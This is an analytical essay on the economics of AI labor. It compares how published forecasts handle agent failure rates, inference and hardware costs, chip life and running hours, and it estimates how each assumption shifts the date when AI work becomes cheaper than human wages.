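A more expensive model can also cost less per completed task when failures are expensive. PitchBook (2026), which does research for investors, estimated that an agent task using 60,000 input tokens and 12,000 output tokens costs $1.20 per attempt with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 26 cents with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also assumed that a failure costs $17. Suppose Mythos 5 succeeds 90% of the time and Gemini 75%, and each failed attempt costs the full $17. The total per completed task is then about $3.20 with Mythos 5 and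 $6.00 with Gemini. These success rates are illustrative, and with equal rates Gemini would be cheaper.

### Do costs explode on long tasks?

Stakenborg (2026), in *Agent Economics*, argues that cheaper inference can't make agents economical for long tasks. The argument builds on an earlier suggestion by Ord that agents fail at a constant rate as they work, much as radioactive atoms decay. An agent that completes half of all five-hour tasks would then complete a quarter of ten-hour tasks and an eighth of fifteen-hour ones. If a task takes a person t hours and the agent's time horizon is T, then

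expected attempts per success = 2^(t / T)

Human pay rises in proportion to task length, while the number of attempts an agent needs rises exponentially. Stakenborg assumes a five-hour horizon, a person paid $150 an hour, and 80 agent steps per human-equivalent hour at 22 cents per step. The costs below also include extra for longer conversations and human oversight.

| Task length | Chance of success | Expected attempts | Agent cost per success | Human cost |
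|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 57.4% | 1.7 | $195 | $600 |
| 8 hours | 33.0% | 3.0 | $597 | $1,200 |
| 16 hours | 10.9% | 9.2 | $3,286 | $2,400 |
| 40 hours | 0.4% | 256 | $243,000 | $6,000 |
| 80 hours | 0.002% | 65,536 | $124 million | $12,000 |

No firm would pay the $124 million, because it would give up after a failure or two and hire a person instead. One failed attempt at the 80-hour task before hiring would raise the total cost from $12,000 to about $13,900. The exponential growth in the table means only that agents stop saving money on tasks much longer than their horizon.

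The model also gives the length at which the saving disappears. If k is the inference cost per human-equivalent hour of one attempt and W is the wage, and we ignore oversight and the extra cost of long conversations, the agent breaks even at

t = T × log2(W / k)

With Stakenborg's figures, k is $17.60 and the break-even length is about 15 hours. Doubling the horizon to ten hours doubles the break-even length to 31 hours, not the 40 to 60 hours Stakenborg gives, which don't follow from the formula. Making inference ten times cheaper has about the same effect as doubling the horizon, raising the break-even length from 15 hours to 32. If prices fall that much in a year, cheaper inference considerably extends the range of economical tasks. But each further tenfold price cut adds only another 17 hours, while each further doubling of the horizon doubles the break-even length again. The horizon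 therefore matters more in the long run, as Stakenborg argues.

The failure rate may not be constant, either. Gus Hamilton reanalyzed METR's data and found that a rate that falls as the agent gets further into a task fits about equally well, and Ord thinks Hamilton is probably right. The expected number of attempts then becomes

2^((t / T)^κ)

Hamilton estimated κ at about 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models, where a value of 1 is equivalent to the constant rate. At 0.7, a 40-hour task takes about 20 attempts instead of 256. The next table gives the break-even length under both versions. The rows with review assume someone spends 20% of the human working time checking each attempt.

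| Assumptions | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate (κ = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Stakenborg's figures, no review | 15 hours | 25 hours |
| Inference ten times cheaper | 32 hours | 71 hours |
| Horizon twice as long | 31 hours | 50 hours |
| With review | 8 hours | 10 hours |
| With review, inference ten times cheaper | 11 hours | 16 hours |
| With review, horizon twice as long | 17 hours | 21 hours |

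Without human review, a tenfold price cut nearly triples the break-even length if the failure rate falls over time. Human review takes away most of that gain. Stakenborg's claim that cheaper inference can't solve the problem is therefore stronger for work that people have to check than for work with good automatic tests.

Both versions of the model make the doubtful assumption that every attempt at tasks of a given length has the same chance of success. METR quotes results for AlphaCode, which writes programs to solve contest problems. It solved just over 15% of the problems with a thousand attempts at each, and just over 30% with a million. If all the problems had been equally hard and the attempts independent, a million attempts would have solved practically all of them. Some problems were evidently easy for the system and others nearly impossible.

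METR suggests a similar limit for open-ended optimization, where running an agent twice won't double the gain if agents can find only certain kinds of improvement. The average number of attempts is therefore misleading for a firm, because an agent usually needs only one or two tries at a task it can do but may still fail at other tasks after 65,536.

Splitting a long task into shorter ones can be cheaper than retrying the whole task. In Stakenborg's table of costs, a two-hour task costs $94 per success, so a 24-hour task split into twelve such pieces costs $1,125. The eleven handoffs between pieces, each costing a tenth of an hour's human pay, add $165. The total of $1,290 is about a third of the $3,600 a person would charge. Stakenborg's own estimate for splitting such a task is much higher, at one to two times the human cost. The main difficulty is that planning, design and original research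 often don't divide into two-hour pieces that someone can check separately.

The five-hour horizon is also out of date. If horizons have doubled every seven months since Stakenborg wrote in February 2026, the horizon in December would be about 13 hours, and agents would break even on tasks of about 42 hours without review. If horizons have doubled every three months, as in the reanalysis of METR's data, the horizon would be about 50 hours and the break-even length about 155 hours. With review at 20% of human time, the break-even lengths would be 22 and 83 hours.

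## How do published forecasts differ on these assumptions?

Forecasters of AI labor disagree most about how to measure a worker. Some count the operations a human brain might perform, some count tokens, and others ask only whether an AI system can do the work. Few state how many hours they assume the machine or the person works, though readers can usually infer this from the arithmetic. In several forecasts, changing only the hours would change the result by a factor of three or four.

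### From training costs to running costs

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy was mainly about training. Cotra estimated how much computing was needed to train a system comparable to the human brain, allowed for better algorithms, and looked for the year when a developer could use that much. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) takes Cotra's central estimate as 10^36.5 operations, with a range from 10^33 to 10^41. Cotra's median date was 2050, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). A date like this depends on the price of computing, because training takes so much of it, but not on wages or on how many hours a year each copy works.

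Tom Davidson estimated the training requirement in the same way in his Full Takeoff Model (2023). He also split AI research into many tasks and estimated how much more training an AI would need to do all of them than to do 20% of them. In the model, AI that can do some of these tasks speeds up progress toward AI that can do the rest.

Davidson also assumed that developers could make up for less training with more running time. A model too small for a task may still manage it by working on it for longer, for instance by writing many answers and keeping the best. AI can then take over a task earlier than its training alone would allow, but each hour of work costs more. AI may therefore be able to do a task long before it is cheap enough to use.

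With Davidson's own settings, the model gave a date of 2040 for AI that could do all the tasks. Computing and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected. The AI Futures Project reports that with newer data, the same model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

### The price of one AI worker

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, asked whether AI could make the world economy grow by more than 30% a year. One of their models has no technological progress at all. The economy saves part of its output and spends some of the savings on AI workers, who produce more output, which pays for more AI workers. Growth then depends on what it costs to build an AI system that does as much work as one person. Using figures for the US economy, they found that growth exceeds 30% a year if

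c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

where c is the cost of one AI worker and s is the share of output that the economy saves.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimated c from the brain's computing speed. A brain performing 10^15 operations a second performs about 3 × 10^22 a year, and they calculated that a dollar of hardware provides about 2 × 10^18. That makes c about $15,000, and growth explodes if the economy saves at least 20% of its output, which is in line with past savings rates in Western countries. If the brain performs 10^16 operations a second, c is $150,000 and the economy would have to save all its output. They thought explosive growth looked unlikely at current prices if this higher estimate was right.

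The AI worker in this calculation runs all year, but the employee it replaces works about 2,000 hours. If it runs at human speed and there is work for it at every hour, it replaces 4.38 people. The cost per person replaced falls from $15,000 to about $3,400, and the required savings rate from 20% to 7%. For the higher brain estimate, the cost falls to about $34,000 and the required savings rate to 36%. Erdil and Besiroglu note that East Asian countries have saved as much as 40%, so changing only the assumption about hours can make the outcome they call "unlikely" possible.

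Their $15,000 estimate contains two mistakes that largely cancel. It assumes that an H100 costs $30,000, uses another $30,000 of energy over three years, and runs at 40% of its top speed. At that speed, the chip does the work of 1.6 brains, so each brain costs $37,500. The $15,000 is closer to the cost of one year's work, but the growth model requires the cost of the whole AI worker. The energy figure is also about ten times what electricity would cost over three years for the first section's example chip. With that smaller bill, a brain costs about $21,000 and the required savings rate is 25%.

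Chip life has a larger effect. The basic calculation assumes that AI workers depreciate by far less than 30% a year, but if chips last three years, about a third need replacing every year. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that depreciation of about 30% would double the required savings rate from 20% to 40%. In their formula, the higher depreciation has the same effect as making each AI worker 2.7 times as expensive.

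They also leave out robots and any rise in the price of computing as demand grows. Industrial robots for jobs such as spot welding cost around $100,000 each, so computing could be the smaller part of c for physical work. But they expected hardware prices to halve about every two and a half years, which would bring the $150,000 down to $15,000 in a little over eight years.

### A different amount of computing for each task

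*GATE* has no single cost for an AI worker. For each task, the number of "digital workers" is

N = C / R

where C is the computing that the economy allots to the task in a year, and R is the computing needed to do one person's work on it. By default, R is 10^15 operations a year for the easiest task and 10^24 for the hardest, a billion times as many. In between, it rises tenfold with each further ninth of the tasks.

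The low end comes from software that reads printed text, at about a million operations per character and 20 characters a second. The high end starts from a brain performing 10^15 operations a second, which Epoch AI multiplied by 10 to 100 because brains are very efficient. Both figures assume that the machine runs all year to replace one worker. Counting a worker as 2,000 hours a year would make every R 4.4 times smaller. Epoch AI allows each end to be off by a factor of 100 in either direction, so the hours are a minor part of the uncertainty.

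The number of digital workers in this model depends heavily on the task. Epoch AI estimated that about 10^28 operations a year were available for running AI at the start of 2025. That is enough for ten trillion digital workers on the easiest task, or 10,000 on the hardest.

Hardware costs vary just as widely. A dollar of hardware provides about 10^18 operations a year, so a digital worker needs a tenth of a cent of hardware for the easiest task, $32 for a task halfway up the scale, and $1 million for the hardest. The hardware loses 30% of its capacity a year, so the hardest task costs $300,000 a year before power or any return on the investment. Only about the hardest 5% of tasks would cost more to do with AI than a $100,000 salary.

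These are the lowest possible costs, and they require a model with enough training for the task. If the largest model has too little, GATE allows a trade like Davidson's:

extra running cost = (training needed / training of the largest model)^m

Epoch AI sets m at 2, based on a 2023 study by Villalobos and Atkinson, which found that using ten to a hundred times more computing to run a model can replace about ten times more training. A model with a tenth of the training a task needs therefore costs 100 times more to run, which raises the hardware needed for the halfway task from $32 to $3,200 per worker. The trade stops when the running cost is 100,000 times higher, at $3.2 million of hardware per worker, a price at which AI could do the task but hardly anyone would want to use it.

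In GATE, high running costs can delay deployment even after AI becomes able to do a task. The model divides computing between training and tasks in whatever way most benefits households over time, so it uses AI on a task only where the benefit exceeds the cost. A later training run can lower that cost enough to justify using AI. With GATE's median settings, AI can do every task by 2034, according to the AI Futures Project.

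GATE bases its 30% depreciation rate on limited evidence about wear from the Titan supercomputer at Oak Ridge, whose 18,688 chips lasted an average of 2.8 years before failing. Replacements installed in 2017 often lasted longer, and the records of newer chips in the section on chip life show far fewer failures. The rate may still be reasonable as an allowance for chips becoming outdated. If owners need a 10% return, lowering the rate to 15% would reduce the yearly cost of hardware from 40% of its price to 25%, making AI labor 1.6 times cheaper. This difference is much smaller than the billionfold range in R.

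### Seven million digital workers

In October 2025, Epoch AI made a count based on tokens rather than the brain. The first section's figure of 0.2 chip-hours per human-equivalent hour comes from this count. Epoch AI first estimated how many tokens GPT-5 produced in a day, using two methods.

Epoch AI combined two estimates of OpenAI's daily token output and got a median of 19 trillion. The first is based on hardware. OpenAI had computing equal to about 1.1 million H100s and used about 44% of it to run models, enough for around 10^25 operations a day. Each GPT-5 token probably took 100 billion to 600 billion operations, so OpenAI could produce 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens a day. The second is based on use. ChatGPT sent about 4 billion messages a day, which comes to 16 trillion tokens at 4,000 per message. Adding a quarter for customers who connect their own software to the model gives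 20 trillion.

Epoch AI then converted tokens into workers, using the two rates given in the first section. A person thinks through about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so 19 trillion tokens correspond to 80 million workers. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5 used 800,000 to 8 million tokens for every eight hours of human work, which gives 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Epoch AI gave weight to both conversions because the METR tasks may not be typical. For example, GPT-5 translates text with far fewer tokens than a person would think through. The combined median was 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

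Epoch AI compares the 19 trillion tokens GPT-5 produces in 24 hours with what a human worker produces in eight, which triples the headcount. Counting only the people who would have to be working at any one moment to keep up with GPT-5 would give about 2.3 million.

| Method | Workers, if people work 8 hours a day | Workers, if people worked 24 hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of thought | 80 million | 26 million |
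| METR's tasks | 2.4–24 million | 0.8–8 million |
| Combined median | 7 million | 2.3 million |
| Brain at 10^15 operations a second | 350,000 | 116,000 |

Both columns are valid, but they answer different questions. The first is better for comparison with a payroll, though it is a little low because it assumes people work without weekends or holidays. Seven million people working eight hours every day of the year would do the work of about 10 million employees who each work 2,000 hours a year. The second column is better for estimating how many human-speed copies must run at once. At least in the estimate from ChatGPT messages, the tripling doesn't depend on assuming there is work to fill the night hours, because that estimate counts what people actually asked for.

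Epoch AI compared its estimate of 7 million digital workers with the result of an older method, which divides the available computing by the needs of a brain. If a brain needs 10^15 operations a second, 10^25 operations a day would support only about 100,000 workers. Epoch AI called this around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but it is about 70 times smaller. The two figures also assume different hours, because the brain runs for 24 hours a day and the digital worker replaces someone who works eight. With eight hours for both, the brain method gives about 350,000 workers, and Epoch AI's estimate is 20 times larger.

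The remaining gap is large and suggests that GPT-5 needed less computing than a brain for the work it could do. On GATE's scale, Epoch AI's median is about 5 × 10^20 operations a year per worker, nearly two thirds of the way from the easiest task to the hardest. The count doesn't measure how many jobs GPT-5 could take over, as Epoch AI stresses, because running more copies doesn't expand the range of tasks the model can do.

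### A million copies at 50 times human speed

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research during 2027. A supplement, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), estimates how much labor this would involve. Dean expected that by the end of 2027 the leading AI company would use 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies of a superintelligent model, each thinking at 50 times human speed. That 6% is equivalent to roughly a million H100 chips, and most of it would come from 10,000 specialized chips for running models.

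A million copies running nonstop at 50 times human speed do as much thinking in a year as 50 million people working without a break, or 219 million employees working 2,000 hours each.

Dean's detailed table has lower numbers for the last quarter of 2027, an average of 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second. That is about 320 words a second, or 32 times human speed under Dean's assumption that a person thinks 10 words a second.

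| Figures for late 2027 | Working years per year, same hours | Working years per year, people working 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Summary: 1 million copies at 50 times human speed | 50 million | 219 million |
| Detailed table: 600,000 copies at 32 times human speed | 19 million | 85 million |

The summary describes the end of the year, while the table gives a quarterly average, which may explain part of the difference. Combining the summary's number of copies with round-the-clock work gives more than eleven times as much labor as using the table's number and ignoring the difference in hours.

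The conversion from words to work is at least as uncertain. Dean puts human thought at 10 words a second, or 600 a minute, while Epoch AI puts it at 380 a minute. With Epoch AI's figure, the copies would run 79 times faster than people instead of 50. But if they used as many tokens per hour of human work as GPT-5 did on METR's tasks, a million copies would match between 2.4 million and 24 million people instead of 50 million. A superintelligent model might need far fewer tokens than GPT-5.

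The same chips can also run either many slow copies of a model or fewer fast ones. Dean calculates that 1,000 of the specialized chips could run 440,000 copies of a very large model at 45 tokens a second, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second. Each fast copy is 30 times as fast as a slow one, but the fast copies together produce only 7% as many tokens, so each token needs about 15 times as much hardware.

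The cost in this forecast is still very low. Dean puts the specialized chips at $600,000 each and assumes they are usable for about four years, so ten thousand of them would cost $1.5 billion a year, before power, buildings and any return on the investment. Divided among 50 million human-speed thinkers running all year, that is about a third of a cent an hour. If the chips ran only 2,000 hours a year, it would be a cent and a half. No plausible error in running hours or chip life would raise the cost close to a human wage.

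The share of computing used to run copies stays at 6% for a different reason. Dean expected the company to have plenty of AI researchers but too little computing for their experiments, so he gave experiments 35%. The section on copying describes this competition between copies and experiments.

Dean's forecasts of hardware prices have been fairly accurate so far. He expected hardware equal to one H100 to cost $25,000 in 2025, $20,000 in 2026 and $15,000 in 2027. The GB200 price of $54,000 given in the first section works out to about $21,600 per H100 if the chip does the work of 2.5 H100s, as Dean assumes for that generation. But rents have risen, so companies that rent their chips have not benefited fully from the cheaper hardware.

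In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that, overall, measurable progress was going at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted. They revised the estimate to about 75% in July.

### Cost as a condition

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), another supplement to *AI 2027*, estimated when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder" and included cost in the definition. To meet it, the company must be able to use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers. Each agent must also finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

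Hour for hour, this means 900 engineers' worth of work for every human engineer. If the agents run continuously all year and the engineers work 2,000 hours, it means about 3,900, and the definition doesn't specify which comparison applies.

The condition is much stricter than breaking even with a wage. Suppose a company has 1,000 research engineers and spends $30 billion a year on computing, Dean's forecast for the leading company in 2026. Five percent of that is $1.5 billion, which would have to pay for the work of 900,000 engineers around the clock all year. The company could spend at most 19 cents per human-equivalent hour, or 83 cents if the agents ran only 2,000 hours a year. If a human-equivalent hour takes 0.2 chip-hours, it costs 36 cents on the first section's example chip, so for tasks AI can already do, the cost may be close to the limit.

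Lifland and Jurkovic reached a similar view from METR's data, which suggested that agents were already five to ten times cheaper than people on average and about five times faster. One version of their forecast extends METR's time horizons and adds a median of four months for making the agents cheap and fast enough, with an 80% interval from two weeks to two and a half years. A second version, which adds up the gaps between a research benchmark and real work, gives medians for this step of 6.9 months for Lifland, 6 for Jurkovic and 13.5 for forecasters from the company FutureSearch. These delays are modest for a forecast whose overall medians ran from 2027 to 2032.

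Lifland and Jurkovic also changed METR's definition of a time horizon to count a task as completed only if the AI system is at least as quick and cheap as a person. They thought this made no difference to METR's results, because METR had spent less on the agents than people would have cost. Ord's calculations in the previous section show why the condition could matter for tasks at the edge of a model's ability, though the later analysis of individual runs mostly supports Lifland and Jurkovic.

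### Forecasts of ability alone

The AI Futures Project dropped the explicit cost condition in its December 2025 model. The model's main milestone is an "automated coder", which can replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes this as the point at which the company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The milestone accounts for cost only through that preference, since a company would hardly give up its engineers for a system it could not afford to run.

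The model estimates when an automated coder will arrive by extending the trend in METR's time horizons to the length its authors think corresponds to one. It accounts for AI speeding up research, and for computing growing more slowly if chip production, investment or energy runs short. Expensive chips can therefore delay the invention of an automated coder, but the forecast never compares the coder's hourly cost with a salary.

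Assumptions about ability move these dates far more than cost does in Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast. A researcher points out in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that changing just one assumption, whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier than the last, can move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project moved its median three to five years later because it had improved its modeling of how AI speeds up research. By April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, had moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028.

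*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added two other ways to estimate the date: extending the trend in how much AI speeds up programmers, and extending the trend in AI companies' revenue. Revenue partly reflects prices, because customers pay only for work they find worth the money, but it is a poor measure of how much work AI does when prices are falling. If revenue grows fourfold in a year while the price of an hour of AI work falls to a fifth, the number of hours sold grows twentyfold.

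Lifland, Halstead and colleagues published their latest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, on November 10, 2026. METR had just estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. The group inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

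Their main methods extend trends in the quality of AI's research judgment, how much AI speeds up researchers, and the share of Anthropic's research that AI already does. They also reran the December 2025 model and kept only the runs that matched METR's new estimate. The resulting medians range from February 2027 to mid-2028. None of these methods uses the price of an hour of AI work, how many hours a system runs or how long its chips last.

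The forecast is therefore about when AI will be able to do the work, not when it will be cheaper for employers. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance that AI will do nearly all work, including physical work, for under $25 an hour by 2043 at 0.4%. The two forecasts disagree a great deal about how fast AI will improve, but their headline probabilities also measure different things.

Leaving out the price probably does little harm for many office and programming tasks, because successful agents already cost a small fraction of human pay. The supply of chips could be a bigger obstacle. Dean expected the world to have computing equal to 100 million H100s by the end of 2027. At Epoch AI's middle estimate of 15 workers per chip, that could do the daily work of 1.5 billion people, compared with a world labor force that GATE puts at 3.6 billion. At the low end of Epoch AI's interval, it could do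 the work of only 83 million people, so even AI able to automate all white-collar work would be too scarce to do most of it. Chip rents would rise, and employers would have to reserve AI for the tasks where it was worth most.

The table leaves out Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts, whose dates depend mainly on training. "None" means the forecast doesn't use a figure for that point.

| Forecast | How it measures a worker | Running hours | Computing per worker | Hardware price and life | Number of AI workers | Can high running costs delay deployment? |
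|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu | A brain | All year for one worker | 3 × 10^22 operations a year | $30,000 per H100, three years | As many as savings can buy | Yes, growth explodes only below a certain cost |
| *GATE* | One person's output on a task | All year for one worker | 10^15 to 10^24 operations a year | $1 per 10^18 operations a year, losing 30% a year | 10,000 to 10 trillion in 2025, depending on the task | Yes, separately for each task |
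| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Tokens | 24 hours of output against an 8-hour human day | 240,000 to 8 million tokens a day | None | 7 million | Not part of the count |
| Dean | Speed of thought | Not stated | 10 words a second | $600,000 per specialized chip, about four years | 1 million copies at 50 times human speed | No, experiments limit the number of copies |
| Lifland and Jurkovic | Coding tasks | Not stated | Whatever 5% of the budget allows | None | 30 agents per engineer, each 30 times as fast | Yes, by a median of 4 to 13.5 months |
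| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Ability to replace researchers | None | None | None | None | No |

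## How far does each assumption move the date?

The latest forecasts leave out running hours and chip life. Adding them could push back the date when AI labor becomes economical. The delay could be years if costs fall slowly, or months if they fall as fast as they have recently. There is no delay if AI is so cheap that a much higher price would still be below the wage.

### Delays for each assumption

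If an assumption makes AI labor k times as expensive, break-even comes ln k / ln f years later, where f is the factor by which costs fall each year. The table uses four rates of cost decline. A factor of 1.3 a year is close to the improvement in chips that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed, and tenfold every four years is the rate Grace used for her brain estimates. Fivefold and tenfold a year are the ends of Epoch AI's range for how fast the cost of a fixed ability falls.

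| Change in assumption | k | 1.3-fold a year | Tenfold every 4 years | Fivefold a year | Tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips work 2,000 hours a year, not 8,760 | 4.38 | 5.6 years | 2.6 years | 11 months | 8 months |
| Chips last three years, not six | 1.75 | 2.1 years | 12 months | 4 months | 3 months |
| Both of these | 7.7 | 7.8 years | 3.5 years | 15 months | 11 months |
| Chip rents double | 2 | 2.6 years | 14 months | 5 months | 4 months |
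| An hour of human work takes 3.6 chip-hours, not 0.2 | 18 | 11 years | 5 years | 22 months | 15 months |
| Review costs 24% of the wage, not zero | 1.31 | 12 months | 6 months | 2 months | 6 weeks |
| $1 billion of development spread over 100 million hours, not 1 billion | 1.23 | 9 months | 4 months | 6 weeks | 1 month |
| The same $1 billion spread over 25 million hours, not 1 billion | 4.9 | 6.1 years | 2.8 years | 12 months | 8 months |

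The development rows assume a wage of $50 an hour and a development cost of $1 billion that doesn't fall over time. Each hour's share of that cost reduces what a firm can spend on computing. Over a billion hours, the share is $1, which leaves $49. Over 25 million hours, it is $40, which leaves $10. Over 10 million hours, it is $100, which is more than the wage, so AI never undercuts the worker, however cheap chips become.

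The rows for running hours and chip life cover only the cost of buying the chip. With upkeep and power included, the two changes together make the example chip 6.8 times as expensive per hour instead of 7.7 times, which shortens the delay from 11 months to 10 if costs fall tenfold a year. Few owners can sell all 8,760 hours in a year. A seller with enough chips for its busiest minute gets about 2.6 times an employee's 2,000 hours from each chip. Dropping from that level to 2,000 hours delays break-even by five months if costs fall tenfold a year, or by 3.6 years at the slowest rate of decline.

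Which column applies depends on the work. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) combined test scores with price records from April 2024 to November 2025. Among the models that offered the best scores for their price, the cost of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. But on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, the cost fell only 1.7-fold a year for scores in the lowest range and 31-fold for scores in the highest. The running-hours factor of 4.38 therefore delays the date by 2.8 years at the slower rate and by five months at the faster one.

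Part of the price fall comes from competition, which reduces sellers' profits but not the cost of producing the work. Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold yearly fall to better algorithms. With hardware also improving 27% a year, an owner's costs fall about 3.8-fold a year. A forecaster who starts from the price of a chip should probably use this rate, which makes the running-hours delay 13 months.

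The same study finds that the cost of running the best available models rose three- to eighteenfold a year. That rate can't serve as f, because those models did harder work each year.

### When a higher cost changes nothing

A firm can start using AI for a task only when a model can do the work and the total cost is no higher than the wage. The date of use is therefore the later of two dates. Let r be the cost ratio when a model first becomes good enough, and v the cost of review as a share of the wage. If AI was affordable from the start, making it k times as expensive delays its use by

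ln(k · r / (1 − v)) / ln f years, or not at all if this is negative

If AI was too expensive at the start, the full delay in the table applies.

For current agents, r is about 3% on successful software tasks (see the earlier section on their costs). Making inference 4.38 times as expensive raises r to 13%, and the factor of 7.7 raises it to 23%. If review costs 24% of the wage, inference can cost up to 76% of the wage, so by this formula the price of inference would have to rise 25-fold before it caused any delay.

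*Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) found a similar ratio on the 220 public GDPval tasks. It valued each successful result at the expert's time multiplied by the median wage in that occupation, and failures at zero. GLM 5.2, a model anyone can download, produced an average of $74.19 of work per task, or $72.27 after running costs. Counting failed attempts, running costs were therefore $1.92 per task, or 2.6% of the value of the work. If running costs were 4.38 times as high, that share would be 11%.

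GLM 5.2's net value fell by 70% when it was compared with experts who had used AI themselves. That puts its running cost at about 8% of the value it produced, or 36% if the cost were 4.38 times as high. Either way, some value is left to pay for review, which Zeinali and colleagues did not include. These percentages are approximate because an AI model judged the results, and it agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons.

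Results for older OpenAI models show more directly that ability mattered more than price. The table gives GDPval figures from Patwardhan and colleagues. In the last column, a value below 1 means that trying the model first costs more than giving the task straight to the expert.

| Model | How many times cheaper, inference alone | Share of results better than the expert's | How many times cheaper, with review and redoing |
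|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5,172 | 12.5% | 0.90 |
| o4-mini | 1,265 | 29.1% | 1.06 |
| o3 | 480 | 35.2% | 1.13 |
| GPT-5 | 474 | 39.0% | 1.18 |

Using GPT-4o lost money even though it was by far the cheapest model to run. GPT-5 cost about eleven times as much to run but saved money because experts had to redo less of its work. If GPT-5's inference had cost 4.38 times as much, the saving would have fallen only from a factor of 1.18 to 1.17.

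By the rule from the section on agents' costs, trying GPT-5 first saves money if its success rate exceeds 24.0%, or 24.7% at 4.38 times the price. The success rate rose by 26.5 percentage points between GPT-4o and GPT-5, which OpenAI released 15 months apart. At that pace, the 0.7-point increase in the threshold delays the date by about 12 days.

For agents whose inference costs 3% of pay, the effect is somewhat larger. With review at 25%, the required success rate rises from 28% to 38%, because more expensive attempts have to succeed more often. If agents fail at a constant rate as they work, their time horizon has to be about a third longer to reach 38%. This delays the date slightly, by about five weeks if horizons double every three months and nearly three months if they double every seven.

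As models improve, review time falls more slowly than the share of faulty drafts. In Lijo's model, if a worker knows how often drafts are faulty, checking time rises with the logarithm of that rate. With the example figures from the first section, the best checking time is about 18 minutes per draft when 30% are faulty and 12 minutes when 10% are, so cutting faults by two thirds saves only about a third of the checking time. For work that people review, getting the fault rate below 0.85%, the threshold at which checking stops, could save much more than any cut in token prices.

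### When the best systems start out expensive

Some new AI abilities cost far more than 3% of human pay at first. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) tests AI agents on long tasks done by typing commands into a computer. Running the whole test cost about $285 with the model Hunyuan hy4 and $30,581 with GPT-6 Astra, which solved the most tasks. Astra cost about $400 per task, which is what an engineer paid $100 an hour earns in four hours.

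If a task would take that engineer eight hours, Astra's cost ratio is 50%, ignoring review and failures. Making inference 4.38 times as expensive raises the ratio to 219%. The firm then has to wait four months for the ratio to fall to 100% if costs fall tenfold a year, or six months if they fall fivefold. If the task would take four hours, the ratio starts at 100% and the firm has to wait the full eight or 11 months. A careful buyer would spend less than the $400, because most of that money went on tasks the agents never solved and on the last hour of each run.

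The effect of running hours is clearer for Epoch AI's hypothetical website, which costs $50,000 to rebuild with the first AI able to do it. Suppose that is the cost on chips that run all year, and a person would charge $20,000. AI becomes cheaper than the person after about five months if its costs fall tenfold a year, or seven months if they fall fivefold. On chips that run only 2,000 hours a year, the same job would cost $219,000 at first, if fixed costs make up nearly all of the total. The wait would then be about 12 months at the faster rate of decline, or 18 at the slower one.

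### Low-paid and high-paid work

The most a firm can spend on computing before AI costs more than a worker is proportional to the worker's wage, so the limit is ten times higher for a worker who earns $150 an hour than for one who earns $15. If both jobs need the same amount of computing, AI undercuts the better-paid worker one year earlier if the cost of computing falls tenfold a year, and almost nine years earlier if it falls 1.3-fold a year.

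The next table applies this to two hypothetical kinds of AI work. When a model first becomes good enough and its chips run all year, the cheap kind costs $3.60 per human-equivalent hour and the expensive kind costs $200. These hourly costs then fall tenfold a year. Review costs 24% of the wage.

| Hourly wage | Cheap AI, chips run all year | Cheap AI, chips run 2,000 hours | Expensive AI, chips run all year | Expensive AI, chips run 2,000 hours |
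|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | No wait | 1.7 months | 14.9 months | 22.6 months |
| $50 | No wait | No wait | 8.7 months | 16.4 months |
| $150 | No wait | No wait | 2.9 months | 10.6 months |

For expensive AI, shorter running hours add 7.7 months to the wait at every wage. The proportional increase is largest for high-paid work, where the wait grows from about three months to almost 11. For cheap AI, running hours matter only at the lowest wage, because the other wages are too far above the cost. If AI costs fell only fivefold a year, every wait in the table would be 1.4 times as long.

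In the few direct measurements for cheaper work, computing costs could rise substantially and still be below the cost of human labor. Wang and colleagues found that the agents' computing cost at most 9.6% of what the freelancers charged. If computing cost 4.38 times as much, that share would be at most 42%.

Review can be a bigger problem for low-paid work, because the reviewer may earn more than the person whose work the AI does. Suppose an hour of work at $15 needs 0.24 hours of review by someone who earns $50 an hour. Review then costs $12 and leaves $3 for computing, so even the cheap AI is slightly too expensive at first. Shorter running hours would delay its use by the full eight months. The firm could use the AI sooner if either review or computing became cheaper.

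### Why the factors don't simply multiply

Each row in the table of delays changes one assumption, except the row that combines running hours with chip life. The assumptions affect each other, so multiplying all the factors would usually exaggerate the result.

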